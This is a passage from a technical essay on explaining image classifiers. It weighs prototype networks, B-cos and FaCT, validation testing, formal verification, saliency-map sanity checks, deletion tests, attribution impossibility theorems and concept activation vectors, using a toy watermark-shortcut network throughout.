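Chen and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of the same kind of network without prototypes. But the explanation doesn't show in what respect two patches are alike. Suppose a prototype for "horse" came from a patch showing a coat with a watermark, where the small network's channels have the values (3, 1). The left patch of the image (2, 1, 0, 3) has the same values, so it matches perfectly, but a viewer who sees the two patches side by side may assume that the coat was the reason. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining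 Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes an additional method to explain the prototypes, so the interpretable network needs a post hoc explanation too.

The location of a match is also uncertain. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes how the software enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the picture and displays it as a heat map. Each cell then covers 32 × 32 pixels, although its value may depend on a much larger area. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2021 that the network can treat two patches as similar when they don't look similar to people, and that artefacts from ordinary JPEG compression were enough to make ProtoPNet's explanations misleading. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) report in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* that prototypes also tend to be repetitive.

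A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts that people have chosen, such as "wing colour", and then computes the class from that list alone. A user can correct a wrong concept and see whether the class changes. Training usually requires images labelled with every concept, and the model may still learn something other than the labelled concepts. Suppose the only concept is "coat", and every training picture with a coat also has a watermark. The network can then fit the labels with a "coat" value of A + 2B. For the example image, its explanation would attribute all 8 points to the coat, although 2 of them came from the watermark.

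Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues found a related problem in 2021. They computed attribution maps for the concepts in such models, and the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. This evidence is only as good as the post hoc maps it depends on. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) cite this study and Hoffmann's in concluding that prototype and bottleneck models often give unfaithful explanations. The final step of these models is readable, but an ordinary CNN still computes the concepts or similarities that go into it.

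### Networks whose contributions add up

B-cos networks change every layer instead of only the last one. They replace a filter's weighted sum with an operation that also depends on how well the input matches the weights. For an input x and weights w of length 1, the output is:

f(x) = (w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B−1)

The cosine is 1 when the input has the same pattern as the weights and 0 when the two have nothing in common. B is a setting, usually above 1. With B = 2 and w = (0.6, 0.8), the input (3, 4) matches the weights perfectly and gives 5 × 1 = 5. The input (5, 0) has the same length but gives 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. A unit reaches its maximum only on inputs that match its weights, so training pushes the weights towards patterns typical of each class.

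For any one image, the cosines are fixed numbers, so multiplying the layers together gives one weight per pixel. Multiplying each weight by its pixel's value gives contributions that add up exactly to the class score. As in the small network, this works only without biases. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) found that in some B-cos networks with biases, the biases accounted for most of the difference between the two leading classes. A map of pixel contributions would not show this, so the standard B-cos CNN has no biases.

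These networks usually lose little accuracy. On ImageNet, a B-cos ResNet-50 reached 75.9 per cent, 0.2 points below the ordinary version. With standard training, the largest drop among 11 CNNs was 2.0 points. With a longer training procedure tuned for ConvNeXt, a newer architecture, the drop reached 5.0 points.

The same paper tested the maps on grids of nine pictures from different classes, measuring the share of each class's positive attribution that fell on the picture of that class. The B-cos ResNet-50's own maps scored 90.2 per cent. Integrated Gradients scored 57.5 per cent on the same network and 26.9 per cent on an ordinary ResNet-50. This is good evidence that the maps highlight the right object, but it doesn't test whether they highlight the right feature of that object.

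As with other complete maps, a pixel's contribution does not predict how much the output would change if that pixel were removed. In the example with the input (3, 4), the contributions are 1.8 and 3.2, which add up to the output of 5. Setting the first pixel to zero also changes the cosine, so the output falls by 2.44 instead of 1.8.

FaCT, short for Faithful Concept Traces, adds concepts to a B-cos network. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues insert a sparse autoencoder between two layers, so that the later layers receive only the values it rebuilds from its dictionary. In the post hoc methods, the dictionary describes a network that runs without it. In FaCT, the network has to use the dictionary's concepts to reach its class scores. The autoencoder has no biases either, so two exact sums hold:

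class score = Σₖ (contribution of concept k)

strength of concept k = Σᵢ (contribution of pixel i)

If we treat the small network's channels as concepts, the first sum is 8 = 6 + 2, and the second, for the watermark, is 1 = 2 − 1 + 0 + 0. In a real network, the concept "yellow" contributed 4.3 per cent of the score for "school bus". When another network mistook basketball for volleyball, the researchers could see that concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs had supported both classes.

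FaCT's accuracy on ImageNet was less than 3 percentage points below that of the B-cos networks it was built on. B-cos networks are themselves somewhat less accurate than ordinary networks, so the CNN versions of FaCT would be at most about four points below ordinary CNNs. Processing 50,000 images took up to 112 seconds, compared with 104 without the autoencoder.

The sums are exact, but people may not understand the concepts in them. In a study, 38 volunteers gave much higher interpretability ratings to FaCT's concepts than to the channels of a B-cos network, but some of FaCT's concepts still scored poorly. An automatic naming tool gave the label "flexible" to a concept that seemed to respond to limbs. In the earlier layers, a few concepts contributed to every decision, and accuracy fell sharply without them. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these concepts represent the layer's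 average values, which would mean little to a clinician.

Advocates of testing can reply that a readable network may still be wrong. We know the small network's complete rule, and that rule gives the watermark twice the weight of the coat. Someone still has to notice the fault and measure how often it changes the verdict.

### The argument for testing

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made this case for medicine in 2021, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They argue that current methods are unlikely to explain individual decisions reliably enough to reassure a clinician or patient, and recommend rigorous validation instead. A heat map doesn't show what the network used in the highlighted region, so viewers tend to assume it used what they would have used.

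A test gives an assessor a number with a known margin of error. If a network fails on a proportion p of images, the chance that it gets n independent images right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a flawless test, at 95 per cent confidence, we set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 images without a failure, this gives 0.1 per cent. If the true failure rate were higher, a test of that size would show no failures less than one time in twenty. The calculation requires no knowledge of how decisions are made, so it applies equally to a CNN, a transformer or a human reader.

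The required number of images grows quickly as the tolerable failure rate falls.

| Failure rate to rule out | Independent test images needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |

The last row requires far more labelled images than anyone could realistically collect, although aviation expects catastrophic failures to be about that rare per flight hour. A single failure in 3,000 images raises the bound from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent. Frames from one video also provide much less evidence than the same number of unrelated images. If developers use the failures to improve the network, they need new images for the next test, because the network has been fitted to the old ones.

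A good overall result may also hide a weak one for a particular group. If only 60 of the 3,000 images show patients with a certain condition, even a test with no errors rules out only failure rates above about 4.9 per cent for those patients.

### When the test set shares the fault

The calculation also assumes that the test images come from the same distribution as the images the network will receive in use. Suppose the small network outputs "horse" whenever the score is 7 or more. Every horse picture in the test collection is by the photographer who adds watermarks and has the values (2, 1, 0, 3), which give a score of 8. The other pictures all score below 7, so the network passes all 3,000 tests, and the assessor concludes that it fails on at most 0.1 per cent of images. A farm camera adds no watermark, so pictures of the same horses score only 6, from their coats, and the network misses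 all of them.

A larger test from the same collection would not help, because the watermark would still predict the right answer. Even a test set with the right mixture of images may miss a rare cue. If one picture in 10,000 shows a lorry with a watermark, there is a 74 per cent chance that none of the 3,000 test pictures does.

Defenders of testing would answer that this is an argument for better tests. A hospital can validate a network on scans from other hospitals and machines, and a developer can alter images to check a suspected cue, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag and the Ferrari. Their test was purely behavioural, but they got the idea from heat maps. An outside collection of images that lacks the tag can reveal the same fault without an explanation. The strongest case against relying on tests alone is that someone has to choose which differences to test, and even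 an unreliable explanation can suggest differences that nobody had considered.

### Proofs about a network

Formal verification can cover infinitely many images at once. A solver takes an image and a permitted change, such as up to 0.1 in each pixel, and calculates limits on the class scores for every image within that range. If the original class's lowest possible score is still above every other class's highest, this proves that no permitted change can alter the verdict.

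If each pixel of the image (2, 1, 0, 3) can change by up to 0.1, the small network's score is lowest when pixels 1 and 4 are darker and pixel 2 is brighter. Pixel 3 is already black and cannot get darker. The score falls by at most 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5, to 7.5, so the network classifies every image in the range as "horse".

Exact calculations take too much computation in large networks, so solvers often use limits that are wider than the true range. These limits never certify a false claim, but they can leave a true one unproved. For example, a solver may find each channel's lowest value separately. Channel A is lowest when pixel 2 is dark and channel B when it is bright, so the two minimums cannot occur together. For changes of up to 0.15, this method gives a lowest score of 6.95, which is too low to prove the verdict, although the true minimum of 7.25 would be enough.

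*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) turns such proofs into explanations. Its method, ViTaX, lets the user choose which mistake to examine, because confusing a stop sign with a 60 km/h sign, for example, is more dangerous than confusing it with a no-passing sign. ViTaX ranks the pixels by the gradient of the wrong class's score. It then finds how many of the top-ranked pixels can change together, each by up to a set amount, before the solver can no longer rule out that mistake. Letting more pixels change can only widen the range of possible scores, so ViTaX can use binary search, which takes about ten solver runs for 784 pixels.

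On traffic signs, ViTaX took an average of 47 seconds per image and returned about 31 pixels. VeriX, an earlier formal method, took 1,536 seconds and returned 765 pixels, but it answers a broader question because it considers every other class.

Wang and colleagues also applied ViTaX to five larger networks with between 10,738 and 693,802 parameters, which took about a minute per image. These networks classified handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, and VGG-16 has about 200 times as many parameters as the largest of them. Wang and colleagues describe the results as formally grounded, but for the solver used here, CP-Star, they cite a paper on probabilistic robustness analysis, and they don't include it in their appendix's list of solvers with guaranteed limits. The results for the larger networks are therefore better treated as statistical evidence than as proofs.

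A proof also covers only the property that someone has written down. The small network's classification of (2, 1, 0, 3) as "horse" is provably stable against changes of up to 0.1, but it would change without the watermark's 2 points. Nobody can write a formula for "contains a horse", so verification usually shows only that similar images get the same answer, which may be wrong.

Other formal explanations identify which features a decision needs. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines an abductive explanation as a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the others take. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction if their values change. If pixels range from 0 to 3, the abductive explanation for the small network's image is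 pixels 1 and 4, because the score never falls below 7 when those two are fixed. The contrastive explanations are pixel 1 alone and pixel 4 alone, because darkening either one enough changes the verdict.

This answer is correct for every possible image, but it contains nothing about a watermark. Canizales and colleagues therefore apply the same definitions to concepts, which they erase from a layer's values. In the small network, erasing the watermark leaves 6 points and erasing the coat leaves 2. Both scores are below 7, so both concepts are necessary for the verdict, and a person contesting it would learn that the watermark was decisive.

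Working with concepts also avoids the computation needed for proofs about pixels, which, according to the paper, are hard to scale to state-of-the-art models. The researchers tested their method on ResNet18, VGG19 and CLIP. The concept "harbour" was enough to produce the right answer for some pictures of ships, as was "forest" for some pictures of deer. An assessor would want to follow this up by testing pictures of ships on the open sea.

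The guarantee is weaker than for pixels. To avoid checking every combination of concepts, the method assumes that restoring an erased concept never turns a prediction away from the original class. This assumption fails if a concept counts against that class. Erasing one concept may also disturb others. Like TCAV, the method can test only the concepts it is given.

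## Do attribution maps report what the network uses?

We can check the small network's maps against its complete rule, which fits on one line. Nobody has such a rule for a large CNN, so there is no correct map to compare with. Researchers therefore test attribution methods indirectly. Some randomise the network and see whether the map changes. Others remove parts of the image and see whether the score falls for the parts that the map marks as important. There are also proofs about which questions we can answer from a map.

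### Randomising the weights

If an attribution map depends on what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They progressively randomised a trained network's weights, starting with the layer nearest the class scores and working down towards the pixels, and redrew the map at each stage. They also randomised single layers and left the others alone. The networks included Inception-V3 and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

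Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass. Its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random, and so did the maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by a Grad-CAM map. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines whatever is in a picture and needs no training. A developer who used guided backpropagation to look for a watermark problem might therefore see neat outlines of the horse and the watermark whatever the network had learned.

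In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the digit images used for training and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. Such a network has learned nothing general about digits and classifies new images no better than chance. Guided backpropagation still marked most of each digit as positive evidence.

The results for gradient × input and Integrated Gradients depend on whether the map shows the sign of each value. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception-V3 had been randomised, but the signs changed almost at once. In the small network, suppose that randomisation turned the final weights from (1, 2) into (−1, −2). Gradient × input would then change from (6, −1, 0, 3) to (−6, 1, 0, −3). A map that shows only the size of each value would look identical,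 although all the evidence for "horse" had become evidence against it.

In an earlier paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues reported more broadly that networks with random weights and trained networks produce similar explanations. Two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients replied in *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) that their method passes the test when the comparison includes the signs of the attributions. The longer paper gives results with and without the signs. This is a practical reason to show the signs on any map presented to a clinician or a court.

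### Disputes about the randomisation test

A method can fail the randomization test for reasons other than ignoring the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to label the digit and another to label the shape. Because only one object determines the label, the correct map is roughly known. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. Guided backpropagation thus passed a version of the test that it had failed on ordinary pictures.

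In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that the randomisation test's results conflict with another kind of evidence. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP scored worse than gradient methods when the researchers randomised the network. But when they blurred patches of the image, those methods predicted the changes in the output substantially better than plain gradients, gradient × input or Integrated Gradients did.

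Part of the explanation lies in how the test measures similarity. A common choice is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps A and B patch by patch. One of its factors is:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within the patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero, and so is the whole factor. A method that ignored the network and generated new random noise each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage in this test unrelated to faithfulness.

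Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should partly survive randomisation of the network's upper layers. The lower layers stay intact, and if they do not respond to some part of the image, no choice of weights above them can make the network use it. When the team randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, LRP maps still highlighted a face and the outline of a fish and left the lake and the grass blank. In ResNet-34, connections that skip layers carried so much of the signal that the class scores before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated, and a network that has hardly changed should get a similar explanation.

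This defence does not cover a map that stays the same after every layer is randomised, so the case against guided backpropagation as a debugging tool is still strong. The test cannot rank the methods that pass it. Researchers now use it more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) keeps the test but leaves out SSIM because of this criticism, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as a complementary diagnostic.

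Whether a map passes the randomisation test can still depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a transformer, compared the model's built-in map before and after full randomisation. The two maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means identical up to scale, so the map fails by that measure. It passes when the measure is the overlap between the most important tenth of patches in each map, which was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

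### Removing pixels

A map can depend on the weights and still be wrong about which pixels matter. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather models, therefore uses "sensitivity" for the dependence on weights that randomisation tests measure, and "faithfulness" for agreement between the map and how the model's output responds to its input. Researchers usually measure faithfulness by removing pixels and checking how the output changes.

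A deletion test removes pixels in order, from the highest value on the map to the lowest, and plots the network's confidence. If the map is right, confidence falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

But a CNN needs a number for every pixel, so "removing" a pixel means replacing its value with another number. For the small network, Integrated Gradients gives the order 1, 4, 3, 2, which we can compare with a rival order that puts pixel 4 first. The table lists the class score at the start and after each deletion.

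| Order of deletion | Replacement: black (0) | Replacement: grey (2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 3, 2 | 8, 4, 1, 1, 0 | 8, 8, 7, 9, 8 |
| 4, 1, 3, 2 | 8, 5, 1, 1, 0 | 8, 7, 7, 9, 8 |

When removed pixels are replaced with black, the Integrated Gradients order does better because the score falls faster. When they are replaced with grey, the other order does better because pixel 1 already has the grey brightness of 2, so "removing" it changes nothing. The network and both maps are the same in each column.

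Replacing pixels causes a further problem in large networks. A CNN trained on whole photographs has not been trained on images with blacked-out patches, so its confidence may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because evidence is missing. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain to avoid this problem. The method deletes the pixels ranked most important from the training images as well, trains a new network on what is left, and measures how much accuracy drops. Several attribution methods did little better than a random ranking, as Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen recount in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026).

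After retraining, however, the test no longer measures what the original network used. Suppose the coat and the watermark each identify the horses perfectly. If we delete the watermarks and retrain, the new network can learn to use the coat, and its accuracy will not drop. The test would then count against a map that had correctly highlighted the watermark in the original network. Later tests returned to the original network but used more natural replacements. One of these, ROAD, fills the gaps with values that fit the surrounding picture.

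### The breast MRI study

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the choice of replacement affects deletion tests on a medical classifier. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts, labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and kept 116 for testing. The classifier was a vision transformer, not a CNN, and its accuracy was only 57 per cent. They compared four replacements: an extreme dark value, an extreme bright value, the darkest value in the scan itself, and attention masking, which removes a patch from the transformer's computation. The table gives the area under the confidence curve for some of the methods, where lower is better.

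| Method | Extreme dark | Darkest in scan | Extreme bright | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

All the methods scored within 0.01 of a random order with the extreme dark value, and HiResCAM scored slightly worse than random. The same maps beat the random order by a wide margin when attention masking was used instead. Someone who ran only the dark version might have concluded that none of the maps was informative.

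Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the replacement, but these numbers support a weaker claim. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were always the top two. When they swapped places, the margin was at most 0.01, well inside their confidence intervals, and the other methods stayed in nearly the same order. The replacement mostly affected how far each method beat chance. The paper also reports two different scores (0.412 and 0.445) for the same test of a method called GMAR, so the order in the middle of the ranking is uncertain.

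Grad-CAM normally explains one class. In a separate comparison, averaging its maps over all three classes worsened its deletion score under attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. A test that compares class-specific maps with general ones therefore partly measures this difference rather than the quality of the method.

Attention masking avoids the replacement problem in transformers, but CNNs have no equivalent. Anyone who tests a CNN's attribution maps by removing parts of the image has to choose what replaces them, and should repeat the test with several replacements.

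### What the impossibility theorems prove

Experiments leave open whether another method might do better. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a large family of methods cannot reliably answer some common questions. Comparing three one-feature models, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, shows why.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution to x | Slope at 1 |
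|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2x − x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

There is only one feature, so any complete method must attribute to it the whole change in output from the baseline, which is 1 in all three models. But if x increases slightly, the first model's output rises, the second's hardly changes and the third's falls. The attribution correctly measures the total change from the baseline but doesn't show how the output would respond to a further increase in x.

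The theorem generalises this to many features. It covers methods that are complete and also linear, which here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley values computed by SHAP, a widely used software package, have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues also make two assumptions about the setting:

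- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline puts some weight outside the range of interest. A black baseline usually does.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour under consideration with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

Now suppose that a user wants to decide between two descriptions of the model near the input, for example that brightening a pixel raises the score or that it lowers it. The user may apply any decision rule, but only to the attribution. Specificity is the chance of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states:

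specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the rule is not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof constructs worst-case models. For any local behaviour and any attribution value, it produces a model with both by changing the function somewhere between the input and the baseline. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the input and still receive the same attribution.

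The theorem concerns guarantees that must hold for every model in the class, and training may rarely produce the models that break them, so it does not show that Integrated Gradients is wrong half the time. It also covers only changes near the input, not how the difference from the baseline divides among the input features, which completeness does answer. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, Grad-CAM or occlusion, because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a small enough change, the gradient always distinguishes a sensitive model from an insensitive one.

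Experiments on three image collections (handwritten digits, pictures of clothes, and small colour photographs) tested whether trained networks behave better than the worst case. The experiments trained ten CNNs on each collection, varied single pixels by up to a tenth of their range, and compared the network's response with what the attribution implied. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to guessing at whether brightening a pixel raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. Plain gradients and two other local methods did no better on images, although they sometimes did much better on tabular data.

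These results are strong evidence against reading a single pixel's attribution as a prediction, but weaker evidence against reading a region's total attribution that way. A watermark, for example, covers many pixels, and its total may be more informative than the value of any one of them. However, the theorem extends to groups of features, so evidence that regional totals are informative would have to come from experiments on the networks in question.

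### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues pair their negative result with a method that does work, which is to run the network on altered inputs. Suppose we want to know whether any change to a feature within a range δ affects the output by at least ε, and the output can never change faster than L times the change in the feature. We try n random values in the range and call the model sensitive if any of them changes the output. This never raises a false alarm, and the chance of detecting a sensitive model is:

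1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For one feature with ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, each trial has a 40 per cent chance of success, so five trials detect a sensitive model more than 90 per cent of the time. For a watermark of ten pixels that can vary independently, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that the same accuracy takes about 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The test also requires knowing L, which is hard to establish for a large CNN.

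A narrower question takes much less computation to answer. To test whether the watermark determined the small network's classification of (2, 1, 0, 3), we can replace the left patch with (1, 2), which has the same total brightness but no watermark. This takes only one extra run, and the score falls from 8 to 6, below the 7 needed for "horse". The choice of replacement still matters, but it is now an explicit part of the question ("what if this patch had been plain coat?").

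### When maps change

When a tiny alteration to the image changes a map, the change is sometimes correct, though people often treat it as a sign that the map is unreliable. Suppose the small network's left patch goes from (1.01, 1) to (0.99, 1). Its contribution to the score falls only from 2.03 to 1.99, but Integrated Gradients with a black baseline goes from (3.03, −1) to (0.99, 1), because the watermark channel has switched off and a different rule applies. Shapley values barely change, from (2.03, 0) to (1.98, 0.01), since they average over partly covered images. The Shapley map is not more faithful here just because it is steadier. An edge detector's output would be even steadier, and it doesn't depend on the network at all.

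Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that the usual stability tests count the network's own fragility as a fault of the attribution method. In one of their examples, the network misclassified about half of the altered images when random noise of up to 0.05 was added to each pixel, and 85 per cent when the noise was up to 0.06. Maps of images that the network classifies differently ought to differ. The paper proposes comparing maps only between similar images that get the same class and nearly the same class score. This is fairer, but the switch in the small network would still count against Integrated Gradients.

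Maps can also differ between networks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, considers features that carry nearly the same information, such as income and debt-to-income ratio in a credit model. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce equally good models that rank these features in opposite orders. No single ranking can then match every model, stay the same across all of them and put every pair of features in order. The researchers checked their four-line proof by computer, and found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

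This result concerns overall rankings across many retrained models and doesn't show whether one map is faithful to one network. In this preprint, "complete" means that the ranking decides every pair, which is unrelated to whether attributions add up. The preprint also mistakenly states that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, since Integrated Gradients has both.

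The preprint still matters for certification. If coats and watermarks always appear together in the training pictures, one training run may produce a network that relies on the coat and another a network that relies on the watermark. Each network's attribution map could be faithful to that network. A manufacturer that retrains its product therefore cannot use the old maps as evidence about the new network, even if accuracy is unchanged.

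Someone who wants to mislead can also manipulate a map, for example by altering the image too slightly for people to notice.

### Improving maps and validating them

Some defenders of attribution maps blame poor results on the choice of baseline, and changing it does help in some cases. Bilodeau and colleagues found that on tabular data, a baseline of each feature's minimum value generally worked better than one of all zeros. But both often performed close to random guessing, and nobody could have known in advance which would work better.

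Another response is to change the network through adversarial training, in which it learns from images altered to cause mistakes. This makes its output less sensitive to small changes in the image. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training concentrates the maps of CNNs on fewer pixels and makes them steadier under noise. However, the maps changed more relative to changes in the class scores. Blurring the channels inside the network during training partly corrected this.

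Adversarial training and blurring did not always make the maps more faithful. The ROAD score for Integrated Gradients rose from 0.42 to 0.49 on small colour photographs but fell from 0.32 to 0.28 on pictures of clothes. Accuracy on ten easy ImageNet classes also fell, from 96.3 to 66.6 per cent, a loss few manufacturers would accept in return for clearer maps. The new maps also explain a different network, so they don't help anyone who has to assess the old one.

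The most promising reply is to validate a method for one network and one purpose. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (2026) did this for a hand-sign classifier. It compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, a variant whose maps fitted tightly around the fingers and looked more precise. When the researchers showed the network only the region Grad-CAM++ highlighted, its confidence fell by 97.4 per cent on average. They concluded that the network used the whole hand, so they chose Grad-CAM despite its blurrier maps. Removing the rest of the image may itself have confused the network, but the researchers also ran deletion and insertion tests on 200 images, with blurred replacements and a random map for comparison.

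Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who publishes an attribution map should also report a randomisation check, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply. That would make weak evidence easier to spot, but good scores would still not show that a map answers a particular question.

To test whether attribution maps show what the farm-camera network uses, an assessor would first choose a specific question, such as whether a photographer's mark determines the classification. They would then add and remove marks on pictures from the farm cameras and record when the classification changed. A rule set in advance would turn each map into a yes or no, for example yes if more than a fifth of the positive attribution lies on the mark. The attribution method would be good enough for this use if its answers matched the recorded results clearly more often than answers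 from random maps and an edge detector did. If its answers matched in all of 300 independent cases, the assessor could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate was below about 1 per cent for that network and that kind of picture.

An assessor who can edit the pictures in this way does not need the maps to learn whether the network uses the marks. To test whether maps reveal cues that nobody has thought of, researchers could train networks with many kinds of hidden cues, give the maps to analysts who do not know what to look for, and count how many of the cues the analysts find.

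## Are the concepts the network's own?

The claim that a network relies on watermarks can be wrong because the measurement is wrong or because the thing measured was misnamed. Global and hybrid explanations both assume that a channel, or a direction in a layer's values, stands for something a person can name. People usually infer the name from photographs, and they can get it wrong even if every later calculation is correct.

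### What counts as "not the concept"

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, point out that the choice of photographs without the concept, which every concept activation vector requires, is rather arbitrary and that earlier work largely overlooked its effect. They treat the vector as random, since a different draw of photographs would give a different vector. In one simple version, the vector v is the layer's average values over the concept photographs minus its average values over the others. Its mean and covariance are:

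E[v] = μ₁ − μ₀

Cov(v) = Σ₁/N₁ + Σ₀/N₀

Here μ₁ and Σ₁ are the mean and covariance of the layer's values for the concept photographs, N₁ is the number of those photographs, and μ₀, Σ₀ and N₀ are the same quantities for the comparison photographs. More photographs shrink the covariance, but the mean still depends on which comparison photographs the analyst chose.

In the small network, the class score is A + 2B. Suppose that the watermarked pictures have average channel totals of (6, 1).

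| Comparison photographs | Average (A, B) | Vector for "watermark" | Derivative of the class score | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same horses without the mark | (6, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 |
| Close-ups of coats without the mark | (9, 0) | (−3, 1) | −3 + 2 = −1 | 0 |

An analyst who used the close-ups would report that watermarks count against "horse", but the vector (−3, 1) mostly encodes the smaller amount of coat in the watermarked pictures.

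*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) offers a partial reply. In experiments on four kinds of data, the variance of the vectors fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random comparison examples, so an analyst can make the sampling noise as small as necessary by adding examples. In the example, though, more close-ups would only bring the vector closer to (−3, 1). TCAV's significance test would not reveal the problem either, because each new draw of close-ups would again give a negative derivative.

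Schnoor and colleagues also constructed vectors that pushed the derivatives for three classes towards signs they chose in advance. This attack works directly on the layer's values. It shows how bad the problem can get, but not how often an ordinary choice of photographs misleads. The researchers leave the general question to future work.

### A horse detector trained without horses

Analysts usually draw the comparison photographs at random from a large collection, which makes a bias as extreme as that of the close-ups unlikely. But photographs of horses also contain more grass and fences than random photographs do, and a classifier can use these to separate the two sets.

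Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this on ResNet-50 with 148 concepts. For each concept, such as "horse", they trained the usual linear classifier on 50 photographs with the concept and 50 without. They then trained a second classifier whose "horse" examples were all photographs without horses that the first had misclassified as horse pictures. The second classifiers were trained without any pictures of their concepts, but they detected those concepts in new photographs with an average accuracy of 74 per cent. The ordinary classifiers reached 81 per cent, and guessing would give 50.

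The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", objects that often appear in the same rooms. The first classifier selected the second's training pictures, which would make the two vectors somewhat alike in any case, so 0.62 does not measure how much of the first vector is spurious. Many papers cite a classifier's accuracy as evidence that its vector represents the concept. The accuracies here undermine that practice, because a classifier trained without the concept came within seven points of one trained with it.

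*Explaining Explainability* (2024) found a related inconsistency between layers. Judging by the TCAV scores for a set of artificial images, the concept "cross" counted in favour of a class at one layer and against it at the next. The concept's vectors from different layers were more alike than random ones, and the paper speculates that they represent different components of the same concept. An assessor who receives a TCAV score for one layer should therefore ask for the scores at the other layers.

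These faults have partial remedies. Comparing each photograph with an edited copy that lacks only the concept, as in the first row of the table, removes most of the accidental differences. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found that vectors represent their concepts better if the classifier ignores the concept's position in the picture and learns from the part that contains it.

### The four button filters

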